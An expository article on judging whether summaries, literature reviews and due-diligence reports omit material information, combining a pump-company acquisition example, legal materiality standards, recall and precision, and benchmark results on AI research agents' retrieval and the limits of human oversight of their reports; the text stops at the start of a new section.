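# Checking whether summaries, reviews and due-diligence reports leave out something important

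## What it means for a report to be complete

Suppose a manufacturer wants to buy a company that makes industrial pumps. Before the purchase, it orders a due-diligence report on the company's finances, contracts and legal position. Every sentence in the report is true and cites a document that supports it. But the report omits a lawsuit filed four months earlier, in which a competitor accused the pump maker of patent infringement and sought $30 million. The buyer could check every citation, find no mistakes, and still pay far too much for the company.

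A report can be incomplete even if every sentence in it is accurate. Judging whether it is complete means comparing it with everything the author could have used, given what the reader has to decide. The problem of incomplete reports arises whenever people rely on someone else, or increasingly on an AI system, to read the material for them.

### Three kinds of report

A summary condenses a text that its reader could in principle read in full, so it has to leave things out. It is complete if it omits nothing material (roughly, nothing that matters to the outcome) for a particular question and reader. For example, the buyer needs a one-page summary of the competitor's patent complaint to include the sum claimed and whether the competitor also wants the court to stop sales of the pump. An engineer who has to design a replacement valve needs the description of the patented mechanism instead,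 so a summary that is complete for the buyer could be useless to the engineer.

A literature review surveys the research on a subject, and its authors choose how complete to make it. Paré and Kitsiou, in *Methods for Literature Reviews*, describe several aims. Some authors want an exhaustive review and try to include every relevant study, even unpublished ones. Others want a representative picture and may search only a few leading journals, or they concentrate on the pivotal works that opened a line of research or changed how people framed a problem. Missing a relevant clinical trial is a fault in an exhaustive review, but in a representative one it matters mainly if the trial's results differ from those of the included trials.

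Systematic reviews have the strictest standard of completeness. Clarkson University's *Types of Literature Reviews* (2020) lists exhaustive searching as their aim. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health care, requires its authors to search registers of clinical trials where these are relevant to the topic. This is because of publication bias. Journals print some results more readily than others, so an author who searches only journals gets a skewed selection. Narrative reviews have the loosest standard, and Paré and Kitsiou warn that narrative reviewers may selectively ignore studies to make a point.

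A due-diligence report is written for a particular buyer who is deciding whether to go ahead with a deal, at what price and on what terms. It is complete if it leaves out nothing that would change that decision. Much of the material comes from the seller, usually through a virtual data room, an online store of documents that the buyer's advisers may read. The rest is in court records, public registers and the press. *AI's Due Diligence Applications Need Rigorous Human Oversight* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), by the litigators Jennifer Filippazzo and Anna Silk, describes knowledge of pending lawsuits and their possible cost as a critical part of due diligence. It adds that AI tools may fail to notice when a seller has underreported its litigation.

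A report can fill in every heading and still leave out something important. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) compared investment reports by AI systems with reports by professionals and found that the AI reports contained nearly all the requested sections. But in a comparison of reports on Apple, the professional analysis covered sales of particular products and detailed revenue projections, while the AI reports followed a generic template and left out indicators specific to the company and its industry. *LifeSearch* (2026) found a similar pattern in everyday research tasks, where a fluent text could cover the broad topic but lack the names, figures or dates that the user had requested. Likewise, the pump maker's report could have a full page headed "Legal matters" that doesn't mention any lawsuit.

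### Source collections and omissions

A report's source collection is all the documents or data that the report could have drawn on. The collection is closed if its members are fixed and listed, like the files in a data room after the seller locks it. Otherwise it is open, and the web is the usual example.

*MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026) tests whether AI agents can find every relevant document in a closed collection, without internet access. The ten collections range from about 4,700 clinical texts to 291,000 pairs of statements and passages. One holds 8,306 contract clauses that legal experts had sorted by type, so the researchers knew exactly which clauses an agent should return. A buyer reviewing a data room has a list of the files but no such labels.

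It is also hard to tell whether a report is complete when it draws on an open collection, such as the web. In *DeepSearchQA*, Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave agents 900 research questions to answer from the open web, and they stress that nothing on the web shows when a search is finished. An agent that finds no more items has to judge whether none exist or it hasn't yet looked in the right place.

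An omission is something in the source collection that the report should contain but does not, so what counts as an omission depends on what the collection includes. Suppose a company is being sued and the seller did not put the complaint in the data room. If the buyer asked only for a report on the data room, leaving out the suit is not an omission. If the buyer asked for a report on the company, it is, because the collection then includes public court records. A complaint that a court has sealed would be in neither collection.

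### When an omission is material

A fact is material if including it could change the reader's conclusion or decision. Courts have had to settle how likely that change must be. In 1969 TSC Industries asked its shareholders to approve a sale of the company to National Industries. A shareholder sued over facts missing from the proxy statement, the document that explains such a vote. A court of appeals ruled that a fact was material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this standard as too low in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). It required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. Nobody has to prove that the vote would have changed, but the fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of information available.

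Under this test, the importance of a missing fact depends on what else the report contains. TSC and National did not tell shareholders that National's president chaired TSC's board, but they did disclose that National held a 34% stake in TSC and that five of TSC's ten directors were National nominees. Given these disclosures, the Court did not find the missing title so obviously important that all reasonable people would agree it mattered. The Court added that the statement would have been misleading as a matter of law if the companies had left out the stake and the nominees.

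Judges can disagree about whether an omission is material even when the facts are largely undisputed. An investment bank had called National's offer for TSC fair, citing among other things a substantial premium over the market price of TSC's shares. Shareholders who calculated the premium on their common stock from the prices in the proxy statement got 22%. The statement did not mention that the bank valued part of the payment, warrants to buy National's stock, at about $3.50 each instead of the market price of $5.25. At the bank's valuation, the premium was 2%. The court of appeals concluded that the companies had published the good news and omitted the bad. The Supreme Court pointed out that, based on share prices a month earlier, when the companies set the terms, the premium was 14% even at the bank's valuation, and it left the question of materiality for trial.

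The Court also explained that the bar should not be very low, because managers who fear liability for every gap would bury shareholders "in an avalanche of trivial information". Paul Atkins repeated the warning in January 2026 as chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, he complained that the commission's own rules now lead companies to disclose a mass of immaterial information. The IASB, the board that sets international accounting standards, defines "material" so that obscuring information is treated the same as omitting it, if either could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of investors and creditors. A report that mentions the patent suit only in a footnote on page 38, among trivial details, is not much better than one that leaves it out.

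Item 103 of Regulation S-K, which FindLaw reproduces, sets a rough threshold for which pending lawsuits American public companies must describe to investors. They may generally leave out a case that is mainly about damages if the claim does not exceed 10% of the company's current assets, but they must add together cases that raise largely the same issues. If the pump maker has current assets of $200 million, the $30 million claim is 15% of them and exceeds the threshold. Two related claims of $12 million each would also exceed it, because together they come to 12%.

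Readers can sometimes notice an omission from the text itself. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished half-truths, which are true but lack a critical qualification, from pure omissions, where the speaker says nothing. "The company won both patent suits that competitors brought in 2023" is a half-truth if a third suit is pending, but a careful reader might ask what happened after 2023. The forty-page report doesn't mention litigation, so nothing in it would prompt a reader to ask about lawsuits.

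### Recall and precision in a ten-document example

Two measures from the study of search engines help to make this exact. Recall is the share of all relevant items that somebody found or reported. Precision is the share of the items found or reported that are relevant or correct. If *S* is the set of items that a searcher returns and *G* is the set of items that belong in the answer, Gupta and colleagues write them as

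precision = |*S* ∩ *G*| / |*S*|  and  recall = |*S* ∩ *G*| / |*G*|,

where the bars mean "the number of items in" and *S* ∩ *G* contains the items that are in both sets. Researchers often combine the two in a score called F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose the pump maker's data room holds ten documents. Four are relevant to the buyer: the accounts, the contract with the largest customer, a loan agreement and the complaint in the patent suit. The other six, including an office lease and a press release, are not. The table compares three selections an author might make.

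| Documents the author uses | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts, customer contract, loan agreement, lease, press release | 3/5 = 60% | 3/4 = 75% | 67% |
| Accounts, customer contract, loan agreement | 3/3 = 100% | 3/4 = 75% | 86% |
| All ten | 4/10 = 40% | 4/4 = 100% | 57% |

Dropping the lease and the press release raises precision to 100% but doesn't change recall. Including every document adds the lawsuit, along with six useless documents. The selection with the highest F1 omits the lawsuit, because F1 gives the complaint in that lawsuit the same weight as the loan agreement. Gupta and colleagues also weight all answers equally in their test, and suggest graded relevance as a later extension. A recall of 75% therefore means that a quarter of the relevant items are missing, but it doesn't show whether what is missing is material.

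Recall also depends on the collection. Suppose court records outside the data room contain a second relevant complaint. If the buyer's question extends to those records, there are five relevant documents instead of four, and recall for the first two selections drops from 75% to 60%, although the report is the same. JBI, which publishes guidance for systematic reviewers, defines recall as a percentage of the relevant articles "in existence". In an open collection, nobody knows how many relevant articles exist, so reviewers can only estimate recall.

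### What an AI research assistant does, and how people check it

An AI research assistant is a language model with search tools that turns a question into a report with citations. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes a minimal version with tools for searching the web, fetching a page and ending the work. A search returns the titles, addresses and short excerpts of the top results. The assistant fetches pages, adds them to a pool of evidence, searches again, and eventually stops and writes. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) adds planning and analysis to this cycle. The assistant can miss or omit the patent suit when it searches, reads, selects or writes. For example, it may not have searched for litigation, or it may have read the complaint and left it out of the final draft.

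*Benchmarking and Error Analysis* judges the resulting report on whether it is grounded in the evidence, consistent across sources and complete as an answer to the question. Grounding and consistency compare the report with the pool the assistant collected, so the pump report can get full marks on both even if the assistant never fetched the complaint.

The person who receives the report seldom repeats the research, since they used an assistant to avoid that work. A manager with half an hour can open ten of two hundred citations and check whether each page supports its sentence. Going through the pages that the assistant passed over might take days, and it takes a patent lawyer to judge whether the suit threatens the business. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) likewise notes that human supervision scales badly when an agent works faster than a person can review, or outside the reviewer's expertise.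 Much of the software for checking reports also concentrates on citations. Gupta and colleagues note that tools for verifying claims check whether sources support particular claims, not whether the research is complete. Requiring a human to sign off does not solve this by itself, and *READY or Not* (2026) warns that mandated oversight can give false assurance when the reviewers are unable to perform the check.

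Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of supervising work that the supervisor could not easily do. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two definitions. One from 2016 stresses that human oversight is limited, and one from 2022 stresses that the supervised systems may outperform their supervisors.

Some proposals split a task that is hard to judge into parts that people can check, then use the verdicts on the parts to judge the whole. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes this idea and considers it unclear whether it works for research tasks without crisp standards of success. A report is easy to split into its claims, and every claim in the pump report would pass. The procedure could reveal the lawsuit only if somebody added a part that does not start from the report's text, such as a search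 of the court records.

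## Why an error can be shown quickly and completeness cannot

Suppose two people criticize the pump report. One says that page 12 misstates last year's revenue as $90 million, and opens the cited accounts, which show $80 million. The other says that the report leaves out a lawsuit, and produces the court complaint. Each critic can prove the point within minutes because each has a witness, a short piece of evidence that settles a question by itself.

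The author corrects the figure, adds the lawsuit and tells the buyer that nothing else important is missing. This last claim covers every item in the source collection, so no single document can prove it. Usually the only full evidence is the collection itself, together with a judgment about each item. The omission asymmetry is the resulting difference in effort between checking a claim that is present and checking that nothing material is absent.

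### Witnesses for errors and for omissions

Some omissions can be proved by an example that a computer can check. Programmers sometimes write a specification, a list of conditions that a program must meet, and use software to prove that the program meets them. A specification for a sorting program might require the output to be in ascending order but forget to require that it contain the same numbers as the input. A program that always returns an empty list would then pass, which proves the specification incomplete. *When Correctness Feedback Erases Evidence* (2026) describes a method for producing such examples. The method removes one condition from a specification, then looks for a program that passes the weakened version, fails the full one, runs, and gives a wrong answer on at least one official test.

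If the search finds no such program, the specification may still have a gap. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes AI tools for research in economic theory, makes the same point about checking proofs: if a verifier fails to refute a claim, this shows only that the attempts it made did not work.

"This claim is unsupported" is also a statement about absence, since it means that no sentence in the cited source backs the claim. But the source may be only a page or two long, and the reader knows from the citation where to look. Without a citation, checking a claim can be hard too. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise* (2026) tested automated fact-checking with a small, selected store of evidence and with the full store. Of 66 false claims in AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims, the system classified 42 correctly with the selected store and only 20 with the full one. The size of the store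 hardly mattered for claims based on Wikipedia, with 57 of 66 classified correctly using the selected store and 56 using the full one. So the difference between showing an error and showing completeness is clearest when the report cites a source for each claim, as reports by AI research assistants usually do.

### Twenty claims and 18,000 documents

Suppose a report makes 120 claims, of which 12 are false, and a reader checks 20 of them at random. If *N* is the number of items, *d* the number of bad ones and *n* the number the reader checks, then

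P(at least one found) = 1 − C(*N* − *d*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Veterinary scientists use the same distribution to work out how many animals in a shipment to test for an infection, as in *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the “clean trade” of aquatic animals*. For the report, the formula gives 90%.

Suppose the author left 40,000 documents unused and 5 of them are material. A reader who opens 400 of the 40,000 at random, twenty times as many items as before, has about a 5% chance of finding any of the five.

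| What the reader samples | Bad items | Items checked | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 claims | 12 false | 20 | 90% |
| 120 claims | 1 false | 20 | 17% |
| 40,000 unused documents | 5 material | 400 | 5% |
| 40,000 unused documents | 5 material | about 18,000 | 95% |
| 40,000 unused documents | 1 material | 38,000 | 95% |

At three minutes an item, checking 20 claims takes an hour and checking 18,000 documents takes 900 hours, or more than twenty working weeks. This is partly because false claims are common in this report (one in ten), while material documents are rare in the unused pile (one in 8,000). If only one of the 120 claims were false, a sample of 20 would probably miss it too, but the reader could then check all 120 in six hours.

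The formula also assumes that the reader recognizes a material document on opening it. If that happens only 80% of the time, reading 18,000 documents gives an 89% chance of finding at least one of the five, instead of 95%. If there is only one material document, reading all 40,000 gives an 80% chance of finding it. Epidemiologists have the same difficulty. According to *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, proving that a population is free of an infection would require a perfect test on every individual. In practice they test a sample, assume how common the infection would be if it were present, and calculate the chance of having missed it. That assumption is harder to defend for documents, because a lawsuit may be mentioned in only one file, whereas an infection tends to spread to other animals.

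Reading documents at random is also a poor way to find a lawsuit, and a reader with a clue would use it to search directly. But the unused pile holds the documents that earlier searches and screening passed over, so searches based on the obvious clues may already have failed. Later sections describe how to use sampling to estimate how much is missing, and how to search again.

### The comparison with NP and coNP

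Computer scientists have studied a similar imbalance in logical formulas. A formula is built from statements that can each be true or false, and the question is whether some combination of true and false makes the whole formula true. One such combination proves that the answer is yes, and anyone can check it by substituting the values. Yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly form the class NP. The answer is no only if every combination fails, and a formula with fifty statements has more than a quadrillion combinations. Problems in which every "no" has a short proof of this kind form the class coNP. Nobody has found a type of short proof that works for every formula that cannot be made true. Most researchers believe that none exists and that NP and coNP are different, but this remains unproved.

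The question of whether a report overlooked a material document resembles an NP problem, because the overlooked document is itself a short proof of a "yes". Whether the report is complete is the same question with the answers reversed, so a "yes" means that no material document was overlooked, and there is no obvious short proof of that.

The comparison with NP and coNP is only an analogy, even for a closed collection. The distinction between them matters when the number of possibilities grows far faster than the length of the problem, as it does with formulas. A data room of 40,000 files has only 40,000 places to look. If a computer could test each file for materiality, it could check them all in time proportional to their number, which complexity theory counts as easy. The buyer's difficulty is that a person can't check 40,000 files in half an hour.

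A simpler result fits the data room better, and it doesn't depend on whether NP and coNP differ. Suppose *N* digits, each either 0 or 1, are covered, and someone asks whether any of them is a 1. *Quantum Lower Bounds by Polynomials* uses this example to illustrate "certificate complexity", the number of digits somebody must reveal to prove an answer. Revealing a single 1 proves that there is one, but proving that there are none requires revealing all *N* digits, since any digit still covered could be a 1. If each material document is a 1 and every other document is a 0, the buyer faces this problem with *N* = 40,000. The result assumes that uncovering a digit is the only way to learn it, whereas a file name or an index can sometimes show what a document contains.

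Whether an omission is material is also a matter of judgment, unlike whether a digit is 0 or 1. Even someone who produces a missing document may have to argue about whether it belonged in the report. *One note in three* (2026) examined notes by three AI scribes, systems that write up medical consultations, and put 5,898 alleged faults before a panel of reviewers. The panel confirmed 24.6% of the alleged fabrications. Three categories, including omission, were confirmed at only a fifth to a seventh of the rate of the top category. All three required reviewers to judge what the note should have contained or how firmly it should have been worded. Part of this gap arose because reviewers were told to reject an allegation if the note was at all defensible. An omission is often defensible in that sense, because one can argue that the missing fact didn't matter.

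The analogy is even weaker for open collections, because the row of digits has no known end. *Popper on Strict and Numerical Universality* (2015) explains that the philosopher Karl Popper separated strictly universal statements, such as laws of nature, from numerically universal ones, which cover a limited set of cases and amount to a list of statements about individual things. "No file in this data room mentions a lawsuit" is numerically universal, and a reader could verify it by checking every file. "Nothing on the web mentions a lawsuit" is more like a strictly universal statement, since nobody can list all the pages. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example of unicorns, where failing to see one in a particular place doesn't establish that there are none elsewhere. Similarly, finding no lawsuit in American court records doesn't rule out one in Germany.

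### The argument that omissions are "witness-poor"

In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) formalize the argument. They study language models that write answer keys and software tests for other models, but the reasoning applies to any list meant to be complete. Let *V* be all the candidates, *G* the items that belong on the list and *S* the items actually on it. For a report, *V* is the source collection, *G* the documents it should use and *S* the documents it does use.

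Chen and colleagues let the reviewer name any candidate and learn, without error, whether it belongs in *G*. But the reviewer gets fewer questions than there are candidates outside *S*, and has no independent information about how many items *G* contains or which categories it must cover.

Under these conditions, the reviewer can expose any wrong entry with a single question, because the entry is there on the list to ask about. Asking about every entry finds all the wrong ones. For omissions, the proof compares two possible worlds. Whichever questions the reviewer asks, at least one candidate *x* outside *S* remains unnamed. The worlds differ only in whether *x* belongs in *G*, so the reviewer receives the same answers in both and cannot tell from them whether the list is complete.

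In the ten-document data room from the previous section, the author used the accounts, the customer contract and the loan agreement, which leaves seven documents. A reviewer opens six of them and finds a lease, a press release and four other irrelevant papers. The seventh could be another press release or the complaint in the patent suit. Even a skilled lawyer could not tell which from the other nine documents.

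The mathematics here is modest and rests on the fact that neither people nor machines can be certain about a document they haven't opened. The reviewer might still have opened the complaint among the first six by luck, and someone who reads 38,000 of 40,000 documents at random has a 95% chance of finding the only material one. Chen and colleagues point out that their result still allows a reviewer to notice omissions, but not to certify that there are none. They add that a reviewer who volunteers missing items may also introduce new errors.

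If reviewers only strike out wrong entries, each round of review can make a report more accurate (higher precision) but not more complete (higher recall). In the ten-document example, dropping the lease and the press release did not bring in the missing lawsuit.

### When absence is easy to check

The simplest exception is a small collection. A lawyer can read all ten documents in a morning, and the reviewer in Chen and colleagues' argument would need only one more question. The asymmetry can also reverse. If a report uses nine of ten documents, a reviewer has to check only one document to rule out an omission, but nine to confirm that every document used belongs.

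Another exception is when a computer can apply an exact rule to every item. A program can search 40,000 files for the phrase "change of control", which often marks a contract that a customer may cancel if the company is sold. If the files are readable text and the program works, it will find every use of that phrase. But it will miss a contract that says "if the supplier comes under new ownership" instead. The buyer still has to check whether the rule captures everything that matters, which is another question about completeness. Chen and colleagues found that models that were poor at listing the matching words could write a nearly perfect program to find them, but the prompt had given them the rule.

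A language model can apply a looser rule by reading every file and judging whether it affects the price of the company. For a closed collection, this removes most of the human reading time calculated above. But the model can still make mistakes, and if it overlooks a complaint, nothing in the results will show the omission.

If the rule is exact enough, a computer can even write a proof that something is absent, which others can check. *The Refutation Gap* (Pandey, 2026) studies small circuits used in encryption. Someone can show that an eight-gate circuit exists by producing it and running it. Re-running a 108-gate circuit took 17.5 millionths of a second. Showing that no seven-gate circuit exists requires a program to rule out all of them, and researchers have usually reported only the program's answer. Pandey had the program write out its reasoning as a proof and gave the proof to an independent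 checker. This worked for 111 results, and 10 more followed from a simple counting argument. Half of the proofs were larger than about 1.1 megabytes, the largest was 301 megabytes, and checking them took 1.9 times as long as the original search.

These were small problems. For one step of the widely used AES cipher, researchers have reduced the best known circuit from 108 gates to 88 since 2001. The best published lower limit for that particular gate count is a trivial one of 32, so nobody knows whether 88 is close to the minimum. Each improvement proved that earlier circuits were not the smallest possible, without showing whether an even smaller one exists.

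Prior knowledge can also reveal an omission. An experienced acquisitions lawyer expects any due-diligence report to have a section on litigation, and will notice without opening a source that the forty-page pump report has none. A known total can do the same. If a court's index lists four suits against the company and the report describes three, one is missing. Chen and colleagues accept this exception but point out that the index doesn't supply the missing suit, and that such totals are usually unavailable when the question is what the complete list contains. The lawyer's expectations also cover only familiar subjects. If a river is slowly undermining the land under the pump maker's main factory, the lawyer's checklist may have no heading that would prompt a question about it.

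### Whether verifying is easier than generating

An evaluator checking whether a report is complete has to search the same space of possibilities as its author. This makes completeness an exception to a premise many AI researchers start from, that checking work is easier than doing it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains the premise by saying that generating an answer involves searching a vast space of possibilities and evaluating one does not, which is plausible for a poem or a Sudoku.

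The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He calls a task verifiable if people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the check tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked. One of his examples is BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers may take visits to hundreds of websites to find but are often quick to check. Each question asks for one item that meets certain conditions, whereas "List every lawsuit against the pump maker" asks for all of them, and checking each listed suit would not show whether any were missing. The courts in the TSC case also disagreed about which omissions were material.

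Wei recognizes that checking is not always faster than doing the task. Verifying the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Checking for completeness also often takes about as long as the original work. A buyer can always check a list of lawsuits by repeating the research and comparing the results, which need not take much more work than the original search but may not take much less. In an open collection, the second search can also miss the same suit. Wei suggests making checking easier by preparing an answer key or a list in advance. For the task "Name a Dutch soccer player", a list of famous players would help, but some answers would still take work to verify. The same is true of a list of subjects that a due-diligence report should cover.

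John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, disputes the premise that solutions are generally easy to check. Wentworth argues that people who think about NP problems are looking at problems chosen because their solutions are easy to check. Wentworth's counterexample is that writing a computer program that eventually stops is trivial, but no method can determine, for every program, whether it stops. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth traces a wide disagreement with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to this question, because delegating work is fundamentally viable if verifying solutions is generally easy.

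One reply to the counterexample is that a customer who receives a program that may or may not stop can send it back and ask for one that obviously does. A buyer can likewise refuse a bare report and ask for an index of the data room, a record of the searches and a reason for setting each file aside. This works only as far as the author can supply such evidence, and the open web has no index to ask for.

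Another reply is that the buyer doesn't need to find the problems alone. It may be very hard to tell whether a large program has a security flaw, but easy to confirm one that someone else has pointed out. The same is true of an overlooked lawsuit, and this is a good reason to pay people or AI systems to look for omissions. But it only helps when the answer to "Is something missing?" is yes. After a critic produces the legal complaint and the author adds the lawsuit to the report, the buyer still doesn't know whether the report leaves out something important from the other 39,999 documents.

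## Where material is lost between the sources and the report

Suppose the buyer of the pump maker asks an AI research assistant for the due-diligence report, and the complaint in the patent suit is on a court's website. The suit gets into the report only if the complaint makes it through each of six stages.

| Stage | What happens | How the complaint can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The assistant decides what to search for | It searches for revenue, products and competitors, but not for litigation |
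| Retrieval | A search tool returns a ranked list of results | The complaint names a subsidiary, so it ranks 60th, and the tool returns only 40 results |
| Screening | The assistant chooses which results to open | The title is only a case number, and the assistant skips it |
| Reading | The assistant reads the pages it opened | The complaint is a scanned document that the software can't read |
| Selection | The assistant keeps some passages as evidence | Later finds push the complaint out of a limited space |
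| Writing | The assistant turns the evidence into a report | The draft covers finances and products and has no place for the suit |

Assistants usually repeat the early stages several times before they write, so one loss can cause another. For example, an assistant that misses a news story about the suit probably won't look for the complaint. Small losses also compound. If every stage passed on 90% of the material documents that reached it, only 53% would get into the report.

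### Choosing what to search for

A request rarely spells out everything the reader wants to know, so the assistant has to fill in the rest. In *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, Sharma and Suchdev (2026) asked two agents, one built on an OpenAI model and one on an Anthropic model, to compare Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses. They told the agents to pay special attention to growth in one prompt and to resilience in another, and named no priority in a third. Each agent answered each prompt six times. "Resilience" could mean getting through a recession or being able to repay debts, but neither agent asked which the user meant.

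In four of its six resilience runs, the Anthropic agent searched for credit ratings, cited pages that gave them and used them to judge the companies. None of the other 32 reports mentioned credit ratings, including two from the same agent and prompt. Readers of those two had no reason to suspect that another run would have covered the subject.

On average, two reports by the Anthropic agent had only 5% of their sources in common. The OpenAI agent's reports shared 44%, and 94% of its citations went to the same nine documents, mostly the companies' own filings. Low overlap suggests that each report used a small part of the available material. When overlap is high, several reports can all miss the same thing. An assistant that relied this heavily on the pump maker's own documents would be getting most of its information from the company selling the pump.

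### Finding every relevant document

*MExAS*, the test with ten closed collections, measures how much agents lose at retrieval and screening. Zhang and colleagues asked agents, for example, to find every medical paper that reports a particular drug reaction, or every contract clause about exclusive dealing. Relevant documents made up about 4% to 8% of a collection. They tested GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex, OpenAI's software for running agents, and Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent. Each agent did 100 runs, ten per collection, each on a random half of the documents.

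The agents were good at picking out the relevant documents from a set they were given. With 100 documents per task, half of them relevant, they reached an F1 of 93% to 94%. When they had to search the collections, Opus 5.5 had the best F1, at 64.4%.

This 30-point gap probably overstates how much the search lost, because relevant documents are much rarer in the collections than in the samples. Suppose an agent accepts 94% of relevant documents and 6% of irrelevant ones. From 50 relevant and 50 irrelevant documents, it returns 47 relevant and 3 irrelevant ones, for an F1 of 94%. From 1,000 documents of which 50 are relevant, it returns the same 47 relevant ones and 57 irrelevant ones. Its F1 drops to 61%, even though it has read every document and judged them as accurately as before. Zhang and colleagues also attribute the lower precision largely to how rare relevant documents are.

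Recall doesn't have this problem. The table gives averages over the 100 runs. Its last row is a comparison in which a cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna, read every document.

| Agent | Recall | Precision | Text processed, as a multiple of the collection | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.8% | 64.9% | 0.06 | $36 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.6% | 65.0% | 0.08 | $173 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.9% | 60.9% | 2.56 | $317 |
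| GPT-6 Luna, reading everything | 80.8% | 43.5% | 1.61 | $29 |

The clearest evidence that searching loses documents comes from a test by Zhang and colleagues, who varied the size of the collections. The two GPT agents found 80% and 84% of the relevant documents when they searched a tenth of each collection, but 48% and 53% when they searched all of it. Opus 5.5 fell only from 84% to 81%.

### Filtering rules and sub-agents

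The agents' recall varied widely, mainly because they read very different amounts. The GPT agents mostly wrote filtering rules. The largest collection holds 290,956 pairs of a statement and a passage, and the task is to find every statement that its passage contradicts. GPT-6.1 Sol printed 295 of the pairs and wrote rules based on clues such as negations, numbers and dates. It ran the rules over the whole collection and refined them over several rounds. It never saw any of the text of 98.9% of the pairs. It found 2,057 of the 11,638 contradictions, a recall of 18%, including 1,523 whose text it had not seen.

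Filtering rules take little compute, but they miss whatever nobody anticipated, as the search for "change of control" did in the previous section. In a collection of factual claims, GPT-6 Astra filtered out claims whose words also appeared in the evidence. One false claim had swapped two reviewers' ratings, and the rule removed it because both numbers were in the evidence. When a GPT agent saw most of a relevant document's text, it returned that document 91% of the time, which suggests that most of the loss happened before the agent read the documents.

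In 99 of its 100 runs, Opus 5.5 divided the documents among sub-agents, instances of a smaller model that each read a batch and reported back. The median number of sub-agents was 56.5. On the contradictions task, it split the collection into 179 batches, and its recall was 80%.

This strategy moves some of the loss to the screening stage. For the task on drug reactions, Opus 5.5 filtered the articles by keyword, had sub-agents rate excerpts from the remaining ones, and kept the articles that scored above a cutoff it chose. Of 232 relevant articles it missed, 196 had passed the keyword filter but scored below the cutoff. Human reviewers lose studies in a similar way when they reject them based on an abstract. Opus 5.5 could also include too much. Its sub-agents marked 5,161 of the statement pairs as uncertain, and Opus 5.5 included all of them after inspecting 30, so only 55% of the pairs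 it returned were right.

GPT-6 Luna's result weakens the case for both strategies. Luna read every document and came within about a point of Opus 5.5's recall at less than a tenth of the cost. More than half of the documents it returned were irrelevant, but sorting through those would be far less work for a stronger model or a person than going through the documents it rejected. Luna still missed almost a fifth of the relevant documents.

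### Knowing when to stop

An assistant searching the open web also has to distinguish material that doesn't exist from material it hasn't found yet. If three searches for lawsuits against the pump maker return nothing, the company may never have been sued, or the lawsuits may name a subsidiary.

In *DeepSearchQA*, Gupta and colleagues found that some agents stopped too early and missed the more obscure items. Others hedged by adding doubtful answers in the hope of catching the right ones. In January 2026 the best system, Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent, gave exactly the right answer or list for 66.1% of the questions. For 10.3% it gave everything correct plus some wrong extras, and for 10.0% it gave nothing correct. For the remaining 14% or so, it found some of the right items and missed others. Its F1 score, which gives credit for partial lists, was 81.9%. This makes the agent look considerably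 more dependable than it was for a user who needed the whole list.

Newer models score higher on *DeepSearchQA*. OpenRouter, which sells access to many AI models, ran the test in August 2026 with different search providers and search limits. The best of the four models it tested, Claude Opus 5, reached 77.0% accuracy with the highest search limit. The score-tracking site LLM Stats lists 0.931 for Claude Opus 4.8. If that is an F1 score, it compares with 0.819 for the leader in January. *DeepSearchQA* grades only the final answer, so we can't tell from these scores at which stage the missing items were lost.

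### Whether the documents read are typical

An assistant can also stop searching after reading a one-sided selection of documents. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the documents an agent reads reflect the collection available to it. Each document had a score from −1 to 1 showing which side of a question it supported and how strongly. They compared the average score of the documents the agent opened with the average for the whole collection.

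Suppose a collection holds five studies that favor a drug (score 1) and five that count against it (score −1). The average is 0. An agent that reads three of the favorable studies and one unfavorable one gets an average of 0.5, and may report that the drug works while citing every study it read accurately.

Xiao and colleagues had Open Deep Research, a public agent, search the same documents on 36 debated questions under two conditions, with either supporting or opposing documents at the top of the results. After two documents, the average stance of what the agent had read differed from that of the whole collection by 0.57. In 49% of runs, the two averages fell into different categories (for, against or neutral). Two documents is a very small sample, and two other models were off by only 0.17 after four rounds of searching on questions from medical reviews. But the order of the results also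 affected what the agent searched for next. Both conditions began with the same query, and by the fourth search the queries differed in 64% of the paired runs.

Xiao and colleagues also propose a correction. It predicts the score of every document in the collection, then adjusts the average using the documents the agent opened, with more weight on those it was unlikely to choose. This cut the error for Open Deep Research from 0.57 to 0.23, though the predictions alone cut it to 0.24. The correction requires a fixed collection and a record of how likely the agent was to choose each document, and a reader who has only the report has neither. If the agent could not have reached some documents, the method gives a range instead of a single figure. With 30% of the collection out of reach, that range is 0.6 wide on a scale from −1 to 1.

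### Reading a page and keeping what it contains

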